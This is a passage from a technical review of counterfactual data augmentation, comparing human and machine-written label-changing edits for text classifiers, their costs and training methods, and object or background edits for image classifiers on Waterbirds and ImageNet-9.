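Joshi and He mainly recommend collecting more varied edits. They tested this by starting with insertions only and adding one edit type at a time, keeping the training set at 1,400 examples. Accuracy on MNLI rose as the number of types grew, and with all six types it was higher than with ordinary pairs. Because the training set stayed the same size, the amount of data can't explain the gain. The starting point may exaggerate the benefit of variety, though. Insertions transferred worst, so adding almost any other type would have helped, whether or not variety itself matters.

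The linear model suggests that narrow edits can work almost as well as complete ones if editors change each robust feature in a fair share of the copies. Suppose half of the copies change one half of the robust evidence and the other half change the rest. Each edit is as narrow as one with a = 0.5, which on its own gives 76% accuracy when the spurious feature is useless. Least squares now gives both robust parts a weight of 4/11 and the spurious features a weight of −1/11, and accuracy is 83%, one point below that of complete edits. Edits that make a review only lukewarm produce the same weights, and the negative weight has the same cause in both cases.

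This result is encouraging for text, where a complete edit would conflict with the instruction to change as little as possible. It also shows that a feature no editor changes still gets too little weight, however varied the edits are. For instance, even a very inventive editor of photo captions will rarely produce a pair whose label depends on what someone believes.

Qiu and colleagues measured the effect of more edits per seed by training T5, another pretrained language model, on the SNLI seeds with one, two, three or four edited copies of each. T5's average score over MNLI and three sets of diagnostic examples rose from 58.6% with one copy to 60.8% with two, 62.1% with three and 64.5% with four. The four-copy set had 8,300 examples, and T5 scored higher with it than with 20,000 ordinary pairs, which gave 61.2%. Qiu and colleagues credit the diversity of the edits, but the training set also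 grew, from 3,300 examples with one copy per seed. Most of the gain over the 20,000 ordinary pairs comes from the word-overlap examples, where T5 scored 67.1% with edits and 52.9% without. On MNLI, the gain was 1.5 points for matched pairs and 0.2 for mismatched ones.

Language models can also add variety by making looser edits. Asking for edits in several languages may add less variety than hoped. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* found that language models changed similar words in the English, German and Spanish versions of a text.

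A more deliberate approach is to list the edit types in advance. *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (2026) uses seven label-preserving types for MNLI. Two raise or lower word overlap, and the others vary negation, irrelevant context, sentence structure, length, and active or passive voice. The procedure discards any copy whose label has changed. Each type targets a known surface cue, so the edits can directly undo the negation and overlap shortcuts. However, someone has to know the spurious features beforehand, which human label-changing edits do not require.

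### Training methods that use the pairs

The other approach is to keep the edits as they are and change the training. Ordinary training shuffles the examples, which discards the information about which edited copy belongs to which original. PairCFR, a contrastive method from Qiu and colleagues, keeps each original together with its edited copy.

Ordinary training on pairs of original and edited texts favours the edited words. In a model with one weight for the edited words and one for the unedited context, raising the weight on the edited words moves the scores of the original and the copy in opposite directions, as their labels require. Raising the weight on the context moves both scores the same way, which helps one member of the pair and hurts the other. Standard training uses the cross-entropy loss, which penalises a low probability for the correct label, so it mainly raises the weight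 on the edited words.

The contrastive loss compares whole texts instead. For an example i, let s be the cosine similarity between its internal representation and that of another text. For each text p with the same label, the loss is

−log [ exp(sᵢₚ/τ) ÷ (exp(sᵢₚ/τ) + Σₙ exp(sᵢₙ/τ)) ],

where the sum runs over all texts n in the batch with a different label, and τ controls how sharply the loss separates near and distant texts. Training minimises a weighted average of this loss and cross-entropy. The edited copy is one of the texts n and differs from the original only in the edited words. The other texts n differ in everything, so the model can use the context to tell them apart.

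Qiu and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on NLI. The table gives average accuracy in percent over the five out-of-domain test sets.

| Training with edits | BERT | RoBERTa | Sentence-comparison BERT | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, ordinary loss | 52.7 | 63.8 | 51.6 | 63.7 |
| Paired, ordinary loss | 53.5 | 66.0 | 51.9 | 63.2 |
| Shuffled, with contrastive loss | 54.2 | 65.3 | 52.4 | 64.1 |
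| Paired, with contrastive loss | 55.6 | 66.8 | 53.3 | 65.0 |

The full method did best for all four models, beating plain training on the same data by 1.2 to 3.0 points. Pairing alone helped three models and slightly hurt T5. Much of RoBERTa's gain came from the negation examples, where accuracy rose from 45.8% to 55.2%, above the 52.5% from ordinary data. The full method only partly repaired BERT's accuracy on negation, which reached 39.2%, below the 41.0% from ordinary data. Models trained with a contrastive loss on ordinary data and its back-translated paraphrases did better still on negation, at 43.1% for BERT and 56.9% for RoBERTa, so the safest way to avoid this shortcut was still to train without the edits.

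The theory behind PairCFR shows that the contrastive loss makes a model use more of the context, but the context contains both robust and spurious features. Two reviews with different labels may differ in "horror" as well as in their sentence structure, and the loss rewards the model for using either. In the linear model, unedited robust features and spurious features look alike in both the originals and the copies, so no training method can separate them from such data alone. Training can only set how much weight they get together.

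Fan and colleagues show that a suitable blend of the classifier trained on ordinary data and the one trained on edited data comes closer to the ideal classifier than either does alone. At a = 0.5, the best blend gives the unedited features a third of their ordinary weight and raises accuracy from 76% to 79%. PairCFR achieved similar gains of a few points.

Fan and colleagues' method adds two penalties. The first treats the originals and the copies as separate environments and favors features whose relation to the label is the same in both. The second discourages differences between an original and its copy in the parts of their representations that don't affect the prediction. On the human edits, the method raised average out-of-domain accuracy in sentiment analysis by 1.7 points for BERT and 1.4 for RoBERTa, and in NLI by 1.2 and 1.7 points. The first penalty is hard to justify with the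 linear model, where the relation between an unedited robust feature and the label reverses from originals to copies. The penalty would discard that feature along with the spurious ones. When Qiu and colleagues reran the method on NLI, it raised the average by 2.1 points for BERT and 0.9 for RoBERTa but lowered it by 4.0 for the sentence-comparison model.

Later methods combine several kinds of copy. *Relation-based Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Contrastive Learning for Robustifying Natural Language Inference* (2024) applies a contrastive loss to pairs that share a premise or a hypothesis, and reports 8 to 12% higher accuracy on MNLI than training on the original SNLI pairs alone. Most of that gain could come from the extra examples, because the baseline has far less data. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, just adding the human edits raised BERT's MNLI average by 9.2 points over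 training on the seed examples alone.

Bae and colleagues' method, SALAD, pairs each original with two altered versions. A language model edits one to change its label. The other keeps its label but has some words hidden, chosen from grammatical classes, such as articles, that matter little to the prediction. Training pulls the original towards the label-preserving version and pushes it away from the label-changing one. The label-preserving version gives the model a direct signal, missing from PairCFR, that certain differences should not count, but this covers only the words that the program hides.

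On the hard MNLI subsets, RoBERTa-large averaged 73.6% after training on the originals alone. Adding only the machine-written label-changing edits lowered this to 68.8%. The full method, which also adds the label-preserving copies and the contrastive loss, reached 74.5%. Of that 5.7-point increase, 4.8 points only offset the drop caused by the edits, so the net gain over the originals was 0.9 points. Bae and colleagues did not run the full method without the label-changing edits, so those edits may have contributed nothing to its accuracy.

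## What an edited text costs, and what machine-written edits save

An equal-size baseline assumes that an edited example costs as much as a new one. For their 2019 collection, Kaushik and colleagues paid 65 cents per revision and 15 cents per check, and spent $10,778 in all. In pilot studies, workers took about 5 minutes to revise a review and 4 minutes to revise a sentence for NLI. At those speeds, an editor earned about $8 an hour on reviews and $10 on sentences, a little above the federal minimum wage of $7.25.

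The 2,440 edited reviews and 9,064 edited sentence pairs in the finished datasets cost an average of 94 cents each. This is more than 65 cents because the researchers paid for two revisions of every review but published only one, and they discarded about 9% of the sentence data. The average doesn't include the cost of their own time, though they spent four weeks reading the revised reviews.

Checking seems to have been cheap. The collection needed about 15,000 revisions, which cost about 9,750 dollars and left only about 1,000 dollars for checks. Three workers judged each of roughly 10,000 edited sentence pairs, so one payment of 15 cents must have covered several pairs, probably the four edits of one seed. If so, three judgments of a pair cost about 11 cents in total.

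Experts can edit faster. Gardner and colleagues reported 1 to 3 minutes per edit for most of their contrast sets, which are test sets that researchers edit themselves. But experts' time is more expensive, and a test set needs far fewer examples than a training set.

### The budget formula

Whether 94 cents is a good price depends on what else the money could buy. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, put the comparison into a formula. A new example costs 1 unit and an edited one costs r units, where r is the cost ratio. If every seed example has c − 1 edited copies, a cluster of c examples costs 1 + (c − 1)r. A budget b then pays for C clusters, where

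b = (1 + (c − 1)r) × C.

The table works this out for a budget of 1,500 units and clusters of four.

| Cost ratio r | Seeds | Edited copies | Total examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 375 | 1,125 | 1,500 |
| 0.6 | 536 | 1,607 | 2,143 |
| 0.33 | 754 | 2,261 | 3,015 |
| 0.1 | 1,154 | 3,462 | 4,615 |

The whole budget buys 1,500 new examples, whatever the cost ratio r. Spending it on clusters instead always buys fewer distinct seeds, and buys more examples in total only if r is below 1.

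Suppose an edited copy helps a classifier as much as v new examples would. A cluster of one seed and c − 1 edits is then worth 1 + (c − 1)v and costs 1 + (c − 1)r, so edits are better value than new examples when r is less than v, whatever the cluster size. An equal-size comparison tests whether v is above 1. When edits push accuracy below what the seeds alone achieve, as they did for RoBERTa on negation in NLI, v is negative and the edits aren't worth using even if they are free. This rule is approximate because the fourth edit of a seed probably helps less than the first.

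Khashabi and colleagues looked for the break-even point on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions that Joshi and He later used. Workers changed each question so that its answer flipped, adding or removing at most four words, and the researchers encouraged them to continue until a trained RoBERTa had low confidence in its answer. Other workers then answered the edited questions, and the researchers dropped those without an agreed answer. The process expanded about 4,000 seed questions to 17,000.

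Khashabi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on training sets that would each have cost 1,500 units at different values of r, and compared clusters of four questions with single questions. They report that at r = 0.6, clusters made the model 9% more robust on 339 questions edited by experts and 4.5% better on 260 questions from MultiRC, with no loss on BoolQ. However, the caption of the relevant graph gives the gain at this ratio as only 3–5%. In a separate comparison at r = 1, with 3,700 questions in every training set, cluster size made no difference on two of the three test sets. They conclude that edits are worth buying when r is 0.6 or less.

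The MultiRC result deserves the most weight because training on edits nearly always helps on edited tests. A gain of 4.5% on MultiRC is about 12 questions, so the threshold of 0.6 is a rough estimate from one task.

Khashabi and colleagues' own cost ratio is even less certain. Each edited question cost 20 cents, but they did not know what a new BoolQ question had cost, so they assumed 60 cents, which gives a ratio of 0.33. If a new question cost less than 33 cents, the ratio would be above 0.6 and the case for edits would no longer be clear. They also acknowledge that the calculation assumes workers write the new questions, which is not true when questions already exist. BoolQ's questions, for example, come from Google searches.

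IMDb users write film reviews for free and attach star ratings that serve as labels, so a new labelled review costs almost nothing, while an edited one costs at least 65 cents. A baseline with the same number of ordinary reviews is therefore much too small. Edited reviews are worth paying for only if a classifier learns something from them that it can't learn from a far larger number of ordinary reviews.

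### Whether editing is faster than writing

NLI allows a fairer comparison, because people also have to write the hypotheses for examples made from scratch. In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) measured how long each kind of work takes. They gave professional annotators a sentence from Wikipedia, the premise, and asked for three hypotheses, one per label. In the ordinary version, the annotators typed into empty boxes. In two editing versions, each box already contained text that they could change or delete. One version used a copy of the premise, and the other used a similar sentence from elsewhere in Wikipedia.

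Annotators took 3 to 4 minutes per prompt in every version, so editing was no quicker, though the researchers had expected it to be because it needs less typing. Many annotators worked on several versions in turn and came to the editing tasks with more practice and feedback, which should have favoured editing. Presumably most of the time goes into understanding the premise and thinking of a suitable claim, and a pre-filled text box does not shorten either.

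These are times, not prices, but they imply a cost ratio of about 1 for annotators on an hourly wage. A comparison with the 2019 collection suggests a worse ratio, with r between 3 and 4. Three hypotheses in 3 to 4 minutes is 60 to 80 seconds each, whereas the Mechanical Turk workers needed about 4 minutes to revise one sentence. That estimate is very rough because the workers, texts and instructions all differed, but neither set of timings supports a ratio of 0.33 for NLI.

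Bowman and colleagues collected 8,500 examples with each version and trained RoBERTa-large on them. The table shows accuracy for a model that sees only the hypothesis, where guessing gives about 33%, and for a normal model on MNLI. The last two columns give average scores on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, for RoBERTa and another pretrained model, XLNet. Bowman and colleagues trained both models first on the NLI data and then on each task. Without any NLI data, RoBERTa averaged 67.3 and XLNet 62.7.

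| How annotators made the hypotheses | Hypothesis only | MNLI | SuperGLUE, RoBERTa | SuperGLUE, XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote from scratch | 57.9 | 81.5 | 72.2 | 67.7 |
| Edited the premise | 40.4 | 79.8 | 69.6 | 67.0 |
| Edited a similar sentence | 45.1 | 82.6 | 70.3 | 67.2 |

As its advocates hope, editing made labels much harder to predict from the hypothesis alone, and editing the premise largely removed the link between negation and contradiction, which the 2019 edits had strengthened. Yet models trained on the cleaner data did worse on SuperGLUE and had mixed results on MNLI, and the data took just as much work to produce. Bowman and colleagues think that writing from scratch encourages a kind of creativity whose benefit outweighs the harm from the cues it introduces. Their annotators were not editing labelled examples, so the results do not apply directly to counterfactual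 pairs, but they do undermine the idea that editing is naturally the cheaper way to make a sentence pair.

### Early attempts at automation

If editing saves people no time, the remaining way to cut the cost is to have a program do it. Style-transfer programs rewrite a text to change one quality, such as its sentiment, and are supposed to keep the content the same. In their 2020 paper, Kaushik and colleagues used four of these programs to reverse the sentiment of film reviews. They trained four kinds of classifier on the original reviews together with each program's output, then tested them on Amazon reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews.

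Human edits gave higher accuracy than machine edits in all 48 comparisons. For BERT on Amazon reviews, edits from the four programs gave between 61.8% and 78.4%, below the 80.0% from an equal amount of ordinary data. In the paper's results, machine edits beat ordinary data in only 8 of the 48 cases, although the paper describes them as often better. Six of those 8 were on tweets, where the ordinary baselines for BERT and the LSTM were unusually weak, with the LSTM's at 50.7%, about the same as guessing.

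Some of the machine-written reviews were much less useful than ordinary ones. The linear classifier scored 74.5% on Amazon reviews after training on ordinary reviews alone, but only 62.9% when edited copies written by one program replaced half of them.

### Larger edits

Programs that swap individual words can fail differently, by leaving a text's sentiment unchanged. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a reviewer who complains of having had to rent a Dreamcast, a games console, to play a game, but "can't wait to buy it" for another console. Wang and Culotta's program, which replaces words with their opposites, changed "Unfortunately" to "Fortunately", and the review stayed positive. Howard and colleagues' method kept the opening and changed the ending, so that the reviewer "can't recommend it".

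Their method starts by picking out the words in a sentence that name things, such as "film" or "plot devices", using a database of everyday concepts. A version of the language model GPT-2, which the researchers had trained further on sentences of only the opposite sentiment, then writes a new sentence. To keep the new sentence on the same subject, the method searches for the text y that scores highest on

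p(y | x) − λ Σⱼ (1 − Cⱼ),

where x is the opening of the original, and Cⱼ is 1 if the j-th concept appears in y and 0 if it does not. A large λ makes leaving out a concept very costly. One variant keeps only the first word of the original as x, and a tighter variant keeps the longest opening that is neutral in sentiment.

Howard and colleagues compared several sources of edits by training RoBERTa on 8,173 sentences each time. In every row but the first, 2,203 of these sentences were edits. The figures are accuracy in percent, averaged over 30 runs.

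| Source of edits | Tweets | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9 | 94.7 | 90.4 |
| Swapping words for their opposites | 77.6 | 94.2 | 91.0 |
| GPT-2, first word kept | 78.9 | 94.9 | 91.8 |
| GPT-2, neutral opening kept | 78.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 |
| People | 80.3 | 94.5 | 91.9 |

The machine edits did slightly better than the human edits on Yelp, equally well on Amazon and worse on tweets. On average, the human edits were ahead by about 0.4 points. The paper also reports that machine edits did better on SST-2, but this result is hard to interpret because the researchers had trained the GPT-2 models on SST-2, including its test portion.

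When they read 50 of the tighter edits, only about half had changed the sentiment. If that share is typical, roughly one training sentence in seven had a doubtful label, yet accuracy rose. The edits' relation to the originals seems to have contributed to this gain, beyond the variety they added. When GPT-2 no longer had to include the original's concepts, it wrote more or less unrelated sentences of the opposite sentiment, and these helped less on every test set except ordinary IMDb reviews. Among edits that did include the concepts, those closer to their originals did better on tweets (77.7% against 77.0%) and Amazon reviews (92.0% against 91.5%). These findings suggest that edits can be much looser than human ones but should still be recognisable as edits.

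### ChatGPT against human editors

Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023), in *People Make Better Edits*, ran the most direct comparison of human editors with a chat model. They took posts that people had already edited for sexism and hate speech, and had three programs edit the same posts: ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), Flan-T5 (a much smaller model that also follows written instructions) and Polyjuice (a version of GPT-2 trained to make general-purpose edits). They trained RoBERTa on equal amounts of data each time, with edits making up half of the hate-speech data and a quarter of the sexism data. They tested it on three outside datasets for sexism and four for hate speech, plus a set of deliberately difficult examples for each.

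Human edits gave the best results for hate speech, and ChatGPT's edits did noticeably worse. For sexism, a mixture of human and machine edits did best, and ChatGPT's edits alone came close to the human ones. Models trained with edits from Flan-T5 or Polyjuice transferred poorly. The main differences were statistically significant in all five training runs, except for one comparison in one run.

Many of the machine edits failed to change the label. Two of the researchers read 100 edits from each program for each task, without seeing the originals. ChatGPT failed on 14% of the sexism edits and 42% of the hate-speech edits. Across all three programs, the failure rates were 57% for sexism and 70% for hate speech, so the other two failed about four times in five on average. In one failed edit, Flan-T5 changed the claim that men are more willing than women to take risks into the claim that they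 are less willing, which is just as sexist.

ChatGPT's higher failure rate on hate speech is probably due in large part to its safety training. The sexism edits only removed sexism, but half of the hate-speech task was to turn harmless posts into hateful ones, and ChatGPT often refused. The researchers filtered out its standard refusals but missed some, so the training data contained polite explanations of why hate speech is wrong, labelled as hate speech. Four of the five hate-speech edits that RoBERTa found hardest to learn were such refusals.

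ChatGPT also made larger edits than people or the other programs did. People changed an average of 2.4 words or other tokens in sexist posts and 6.7 in the hate-speech data. ChatGPT changed 11.6 and 14.5, and the other programs changed fewer than 3. In one example, the writer dislikes female engineering teachers, but in ChatGPT's version the writer has no preference between female and male teachers. The edit is valid but rewrites most of the sentence.

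The comparison is somewhat unfair to ChatGPT, because earlier researchers had checked the human edits and removed invalid ones. Sen and colleagues deliberately left the machine edits unchecked, since automation is meant to avoid manual work. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gap would remain if someone had removed ChatGPT's failed edits.

### The price of a valid edit

Sen and colleagues paid OpenAI $162.22 in total to have ChatGPT write about 40,600 edits, three for each original, and label more than 100,000 test posts. Even if the whole bill is counted toward the edits, each one cost about 0.4 cents, roughly 1/160 of the 65 cents that Kaushik and colleagues paid a person per edit.

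If writing an edit costs g, checking it costs k and a share q of the edits is valid, then each valid edit costs (g + k)/q. The table applies this formula to the figures above and gives the results in cents per valid edit. The lower price of a check is 11 cents, which Kaushik and colleagues probably paid for three opinions on a sentence pair. The higher price, 45 cents, assumes 15 cents per opinion. For q, the first row uses the share of sentence data that they kept.

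| Source of edits | Share valid | Writing alone | With checks at 11 cents | With checks at 45 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, NLI | 91% | 71 | 84 | 121 |
| ChatGPT, sexism | 86% | 0.5 | 13 | 53 |
| ChatGPT, hate speech | 58% | 0.7 | 20 | 78 |

When the cost of checking is included, a human edit costs between 1.5 and 6.5 times as much as a machine edit, instead of about 160 times. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because the tasks differ and real checks are imperfect. Nearly all of the machine edit's price is for checking, so a cheaper language model would barely lower it. A model that fails less often would help, but only up to a point. Even if every edit were valid, a buyer who didn't know this would still have to pay for the checks.

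Another model could do the checking, and *Truth or Twist?* examined how the choice of that model affects the result. Models that were unrelated to the one that wrote the edits, and not specially trained for the task, agreed best with human judges. Even the best of them still fell far short of human judgment, and the paper concludes that a fully automatic process may not be adequate.

*COFFEQA* is a recent example of automatic checking, in a setting where it is easier. The task is to answer a question from a passage. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrites the passage so that it supports a different answer of the same type, such as another city or another date. The aim is to train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", and the teacher also checks the edits. Each edit gets a score,

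[L(A′ | Q, C′) ÷ L(A′ | Q)] ÷ (agreement + δ),

where Q is the question, C′ the edited passage and A′ the new answer. L is the teacher's loss, which is high when it finds an answer unlikely. Agreement measures the overlap between the teacher's own answer and A′, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The score is low when the teacher gives the intended answer and the passage makes that answer much more likely than the question alone does. The procedure keeps only edits with a low enough score. The second condition rejects cases where the teacher could have guessed the answer without reading.

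This takes no human time, but it needs a definite answer to compare, so it covers only questions whose answers are people, places, organisations, dates or numbers. It also discards any edit the teacher gets wrong, even when the edit is sound, and the student might have learned most from those sound edits.

The experiments include an equal-size baseline. Students trained on half originals and half edited copies scored higher than students trained on the same total number of examples, all originals. The average gain, on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, was 2.9 points for the T5 models and 1.5 for the larger Qwen2.5 models. On datasets from other sources, the gains were 1.2 and 0.7 points. However, the baseline used the originals the teacher was least certain about, which the paper's appendix shows are poor training data. Students averaged 66.0% when trained on 100 of these,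 and 72–73% when trained on 100 originals the teacher was more certain about. Choosing easier originals apparently helped more than adding edits, and it required no generation or checking.

### What cheap edits compete with

Machine-written edits can be repetitive even when their labels are valid. In Sen and colleagues' data, the five hate-speech edits that were easiest for RoBERTa all came from ChatGPT and all contain the word "filthy". A classifier trained on many such edits could learn to rely on that word. Howard and colleagues saw diminishing returns when they increased the number of their tighter edits from 4,732 to 7,489. Accuracy kept rising on film reviews that experts had edited, but levelled off on Amazon reviews.

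Models can also change too much. Bae and colleagues quote a negative review that begins "Long, boring, blasphemous" and says how glad the writer was to see the ending credits. The human editor wrote "Long, fascinating, soulful" and made the writer sad to see the credits. The OpenAI model that Bae and colleagues used wrote "Short, exciting, delightful" and had the writer enjoy the beginning credits. The model's version is clearly positive, but it also reverses "long" and "ending", which express no opinion here and should have stayed the same.

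Bae and colleagues did not check their machine edits. They trained RoBERTa-large on them and on several alternatives, including copies that a GPT model had rephrased and that kept their original labels. The table shows average accuracy in percent on four outside sentiment test sets and on the two hard subsets of MNLI.

| Training data | Sentiment | NLI |
|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 85.6 | 73.6 |
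| With human edits | 88.9 | 71.6 |
| With machine edits that change the label | 89.6 | 68.8 |
| With machine rephrasings that keep the label | 89.6 | 74.0 |

For sentiment, the machine edits did slightly better than the human ones, so the cost of human editing is hard to justify. But rephrasing the reviews worked just as well as reversing their sentiment. For NLI, the rephrasings did 5.2 points better than the label-changing edits. Wrong labels may partly explain this, since it is harder to make a sentence pair contradictory than to make a review favourable. They can't fully explain it, because Chen and colleagues' machine-written NLI edits gave only 68.0% in the same tests, even though a trained model had filtered them for correct labels.

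Language models have therefore cut the price of an edit without clearly lowering its cost relative to the alternatives, which have become cheaper too. A model that can reverse a review's sentiment for a fraction of a cent can rephrase the review, or label an ordinary one, for about the same price. When Sen and colleagues had ChatGPT label their test posts, it often did better than the RoBERTa classifiers trained on edits. Some of those posts may have been in ChatGPT's training data, however, and it did poorly on a sexism dataset published after its release. Still, anyone buying machine-written edits today should compare them with an equal amount of ordinary text labelled by the same model, which none of these studies did.

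## Image edits that change the label and image edits that keep it

Image researchers use "counterfactual" for both label-changing edits, which remove or replace the object and keep the background, and label-preserving edits, which keep the object and change the background. The human-edited film reviews and sentence pairs contain only label-changing edits, so results from training on them may not hold for label-preserving edits.

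Researchers do not agree on which edited images to call "counterfactual". Chang and colleagues use the term for images whose object has been removed, and call an image "factual" if only its background is new. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Causal Logit Perturbation* (2025) uses both kinds of image and gives them the same names. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, call images with new backgrounds "counterfactual".

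Whether an edit keeps the label also depends on the task. *Counterfactual Generative Networks* (Sauer and Geiger, 2021) presents an image generator that can give an ostrich the texture of a strawberry. This edit keeps the label if the classifier has to name the shape, but changes it if the classifier has to name the texture.

Joshi and He point out that label-preserving edits correct a classifier that is too sensitive to irrelevant changes, while label-changing edits correct one that is not sensitive enough to relevant changes.

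### New backgrounds in the linear model

Joshi and He used their linear model only for edits that change the label, but it is just as easy to apply to edits that keep it. As before, the robust and spurious features are centred on yμᵣ and yμₛ, and ordinary training gives them the weights μᵣ/3 and μₛ/3.

Suppose each image has a copy with the same object and label, but with spurious features from the other class, centred on −yμₛ. The average of xₛy is μₛ in the originals and −μₛ in the copies, so the two cancel. The average product of robust and spurious features cancels too. The robust features have the same relation to the label in both halves of the data. With one feature of each kind, least squares then gives

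2wᵣ = 1

2wₛ = 0

or μᵣ/2 and 0 in the general case, exactly as after a complete label-changing edit.

Both kinds of edit give a model the same weights when they work, but they fail in different ways. With label-changing edits, any robust feature that the editor leaves unchanged loses its weight. Label-preserving edits can't cause this, because when someone moves a gull from the sea to a forest, its bill, feet and plumage all still appear with the label "waterbird", whether or not the editor thought about them. However, any spurious feature that a label-preserving edit misses keeps its weight.

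A program may also draw the new background at random from both classes, so that half the copies get a background that matches their label anyway. If the originals stay in the training set and make up half of it, the link between background and label is half as strong as before, and the equations are

2wᵣ + ½wₛ = 1

½wᵣ + 2wₛ = ½

The weights are (7/15)μᵣ and (2/15)μₛ, or about 0.47μᵣ and 0.13μₛ. The classifier still relies on the background, but less than before. Training on the copies alone would remove this reliance, since the background in them is unrelated to the label, and the weights would again be μᵣ/2 and 0.

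The table adds two other edits. One replaces the background with noise. The other removes the object and gives the edited copy the opposite label. For the model, removing the object is the same as making a review only lukewarm, because the robust features move to zero instead of to the other class. Originals make up half of the data in every row except the first. The last three columns give accuracy when the relationship between background and label is the same as in training, absent, or reversed.

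| Copies added | Weight on robust | Weight on spurious | Same | Unrelated | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 92% | 76% | 50% |
| Noise as background | 0.45 | 0.18 | 90% | 82% | 71% |
| Background from a random class | 0.47 | 0.13 | 89% | 83% | 75% |
| Background from the other class | 0.50 | 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Object erased | 0.36 | −0.09 | 77% | 83% | 89% |

### When a change of object is complete

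The narrow edits that caused problems in text changed one robust feature and left the others unchanged. In an image, replacing the whole object changes all its features at once. If a program paints a sparrow over a gull and keeps the sea, the shape, size, bill and plumage all change to those of the other class, so the edit is complete in the linear model's sense. If the program alters only the bill, the webbed feet appear once with each label and lose their weight, as "two" did in the sentence about the children eating pizza. This is an inference from the linear model, and a real network might behave differently, but it suggests that the text results on narrow edits apply to images mainly where an editor changes a single attribute, such as the colour of a bird's breast.

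Yadav and colleagues criticise methods that rewrite the object and keep the original background, arguing that the background can preserve the dataset's spurious cues. In the linear model, these methods work because they keep the background. The sea has to appear behind a sparrow as well as a gull before it stops predicting the label. The method Yadav and colleagues propose, which changes backgrounds, scored higher on the worst of the four Waterbirds combinations than DDB, which repaints the object (92.5% against 88.4%). But it also used background labels during training, which DDB did not, so the scores don't show which kind of edit is better.

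### Erasing the object or scrambling the background

Chang and colleagues tested both kinds of edit on the same datasets. Their program needs to know where the object is. Given an image x, a mask r that is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and some filling x̂, it makes

object erased: (1 − r)·x + r·x̂

background changed: r·x + (1 − r)·x̂

A copy with a new background keeps its label y and gets the ordinary loss. A copy with the object erased is labeled only "not y", so its loss is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the classifier still gives y. Chang and colleagues also tried training the classifier to spread its probability evenly over all classes when the object was missing, but this did little to remove the spurious correlation.

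They removed objects and filled the holes with plain grey, random noise, the region's pixels in shuffled order, tiles cut from the background, or a scene generated by a pretrained model. For ImageNet-9 they erased a whole rectangle, because a hole in the shape of a dog would still have shown where the dog was. They replaced backgrounds with noise, with shuffled pixels, or with tiles from another class's images. They also altered background pixels in the direction that most increased the classifier's error.

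ImageNet-9 has nine broad classes with 5,045 training images each. One of its test sets puts each object on a background from the next class in the list. For Waterbirds, Chang and colleagues split the test images into those where bird and background match and those where they don't. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the generator filling in for erased objects. The changed backgrounds are shuffled pixels for ImageNet-9 and noise for Waterbirds.

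| Training images | ImageNet-9, ordinary | ImageNet-9, next class's background | Waterbirds, matching | Waterbirds, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 82.0 | 47.5 | 98.4 | 76.1 |
| With objects erased | 80.5 | 50.0 | 95.2 | 85.6 |
| With backgrounds changed | 83.5 | 53.3 | 98.4 | 80.7 |
| With both | 81.2 | 54.2 | 94.8 | 89.6 |

The Waterbirds results mostly follow the linear model. Erasing birds helped more than noisy backgrounds when bird and background disagreed, and hurt more when they agreed. Because Waterbirds has only two classes, "not a waterbird" means "landbird", so the loss trains the classifier to label an empty lake as a landbird. This can lead the classifier to count water as evidence against waterbirds, which is the negative weight in the linear model. The effect was much weaker in the experiments than in the linear model, since the classifier still did better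 when the background matched the bird.

On ImageNet-9, erasing objects reduced the classifier's reliance on the background more than changing backgrounds did, although changing backgrounds appears to work better when judged by accuracy. Chang and colleagues measured this reliance as the rise in probability of the next class when its background appeared behind an object. The rise was 10.1 points after ordinary training, 9.2 after training with shuffled backgrounds and 7.4 with erased objects. It fell to 6.8 when they combined both kinds of edit with a penalty on the classifier's sensitivity to background pixels. Much of the accuracy gained from new backgrounds probably came from having more data. Changing backgrounds also raised accuracy on ordinary images, where ignoring the background should not help, and Chang and colleagues think this is because the classifier saw more images with objects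 in them.

When an object was erased, accuracy depended strongly on what filled the hole. On mismatched Waterbirds images, filling it with noise or shuffled pixels lowered accuracy from 76.1% with originals alone to 73.2% and 71.7%, respectively. A patch of noise makes an edited image easy to spot, so the network may have learned to recognise the patch instead of the bird's absence. Tiles worked fairly well on Waterbirds (81.6%), but on ImageNet-9 they gave lower accuracy than originals alone on all four test sets.

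Neither kind of edit clearly helped on the one natural dataset, Caltech Camera Traps, where a classifier has to recognise 15 kinds of animal at locations that were not in its training data. Ordinary training scored 70.2, where guessing scores 50. The best single edit scored 71.9 and the best pair of edits 72.3, with standard deviations of about 2 points. The sensitivity penalty did as well without any edited images (72.2), and combining it with images from which the animals had been erased gave the best result, 74.0. The animals are often small in these pictures, and the generator had not been trained on such scenes.

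### Real backgrounds from other images

Roder and Schweighofer changed only the backgrounds, but they used real scenes and left the original images out of training. Their program cuts out each bird, fills the hole behind it, and pastes birds onto randomly chosen scenes throughout training. In the linear model, the spurious weight falls to zero in this case. They also reran Chang and colleagues' method, which uses both kinds of edit alongside the originals, and gave it exact outlines of the birds. The figures are accuracy on the lowest-scoring combination of bird and background, with and without the 240 training images that break the correlation.

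| Method | With exceptions | Without exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9 | 33.4 |
| Both kinds of edit, plus originals | 85.7 | 79.1 |
| Swapped backgrounds only | 93.0 | 92.2 |

When they replaced the classifier with a vision transformer, a different type of network, without retuning the settings, the gap without exceptions grew to 89.8% against 45.5%.

Label-changing edits are therefore unnecessary on Waterbirds if the background swaps are good enough. How the program chose the scenes also made little difference. The worst-combination score differed by at most half a point between drawing scenes equally from the two classes and drawing them from the whole pool, in which land scenes are far more common. The model predicts this, because the new background only has to be unrelated to the bird.

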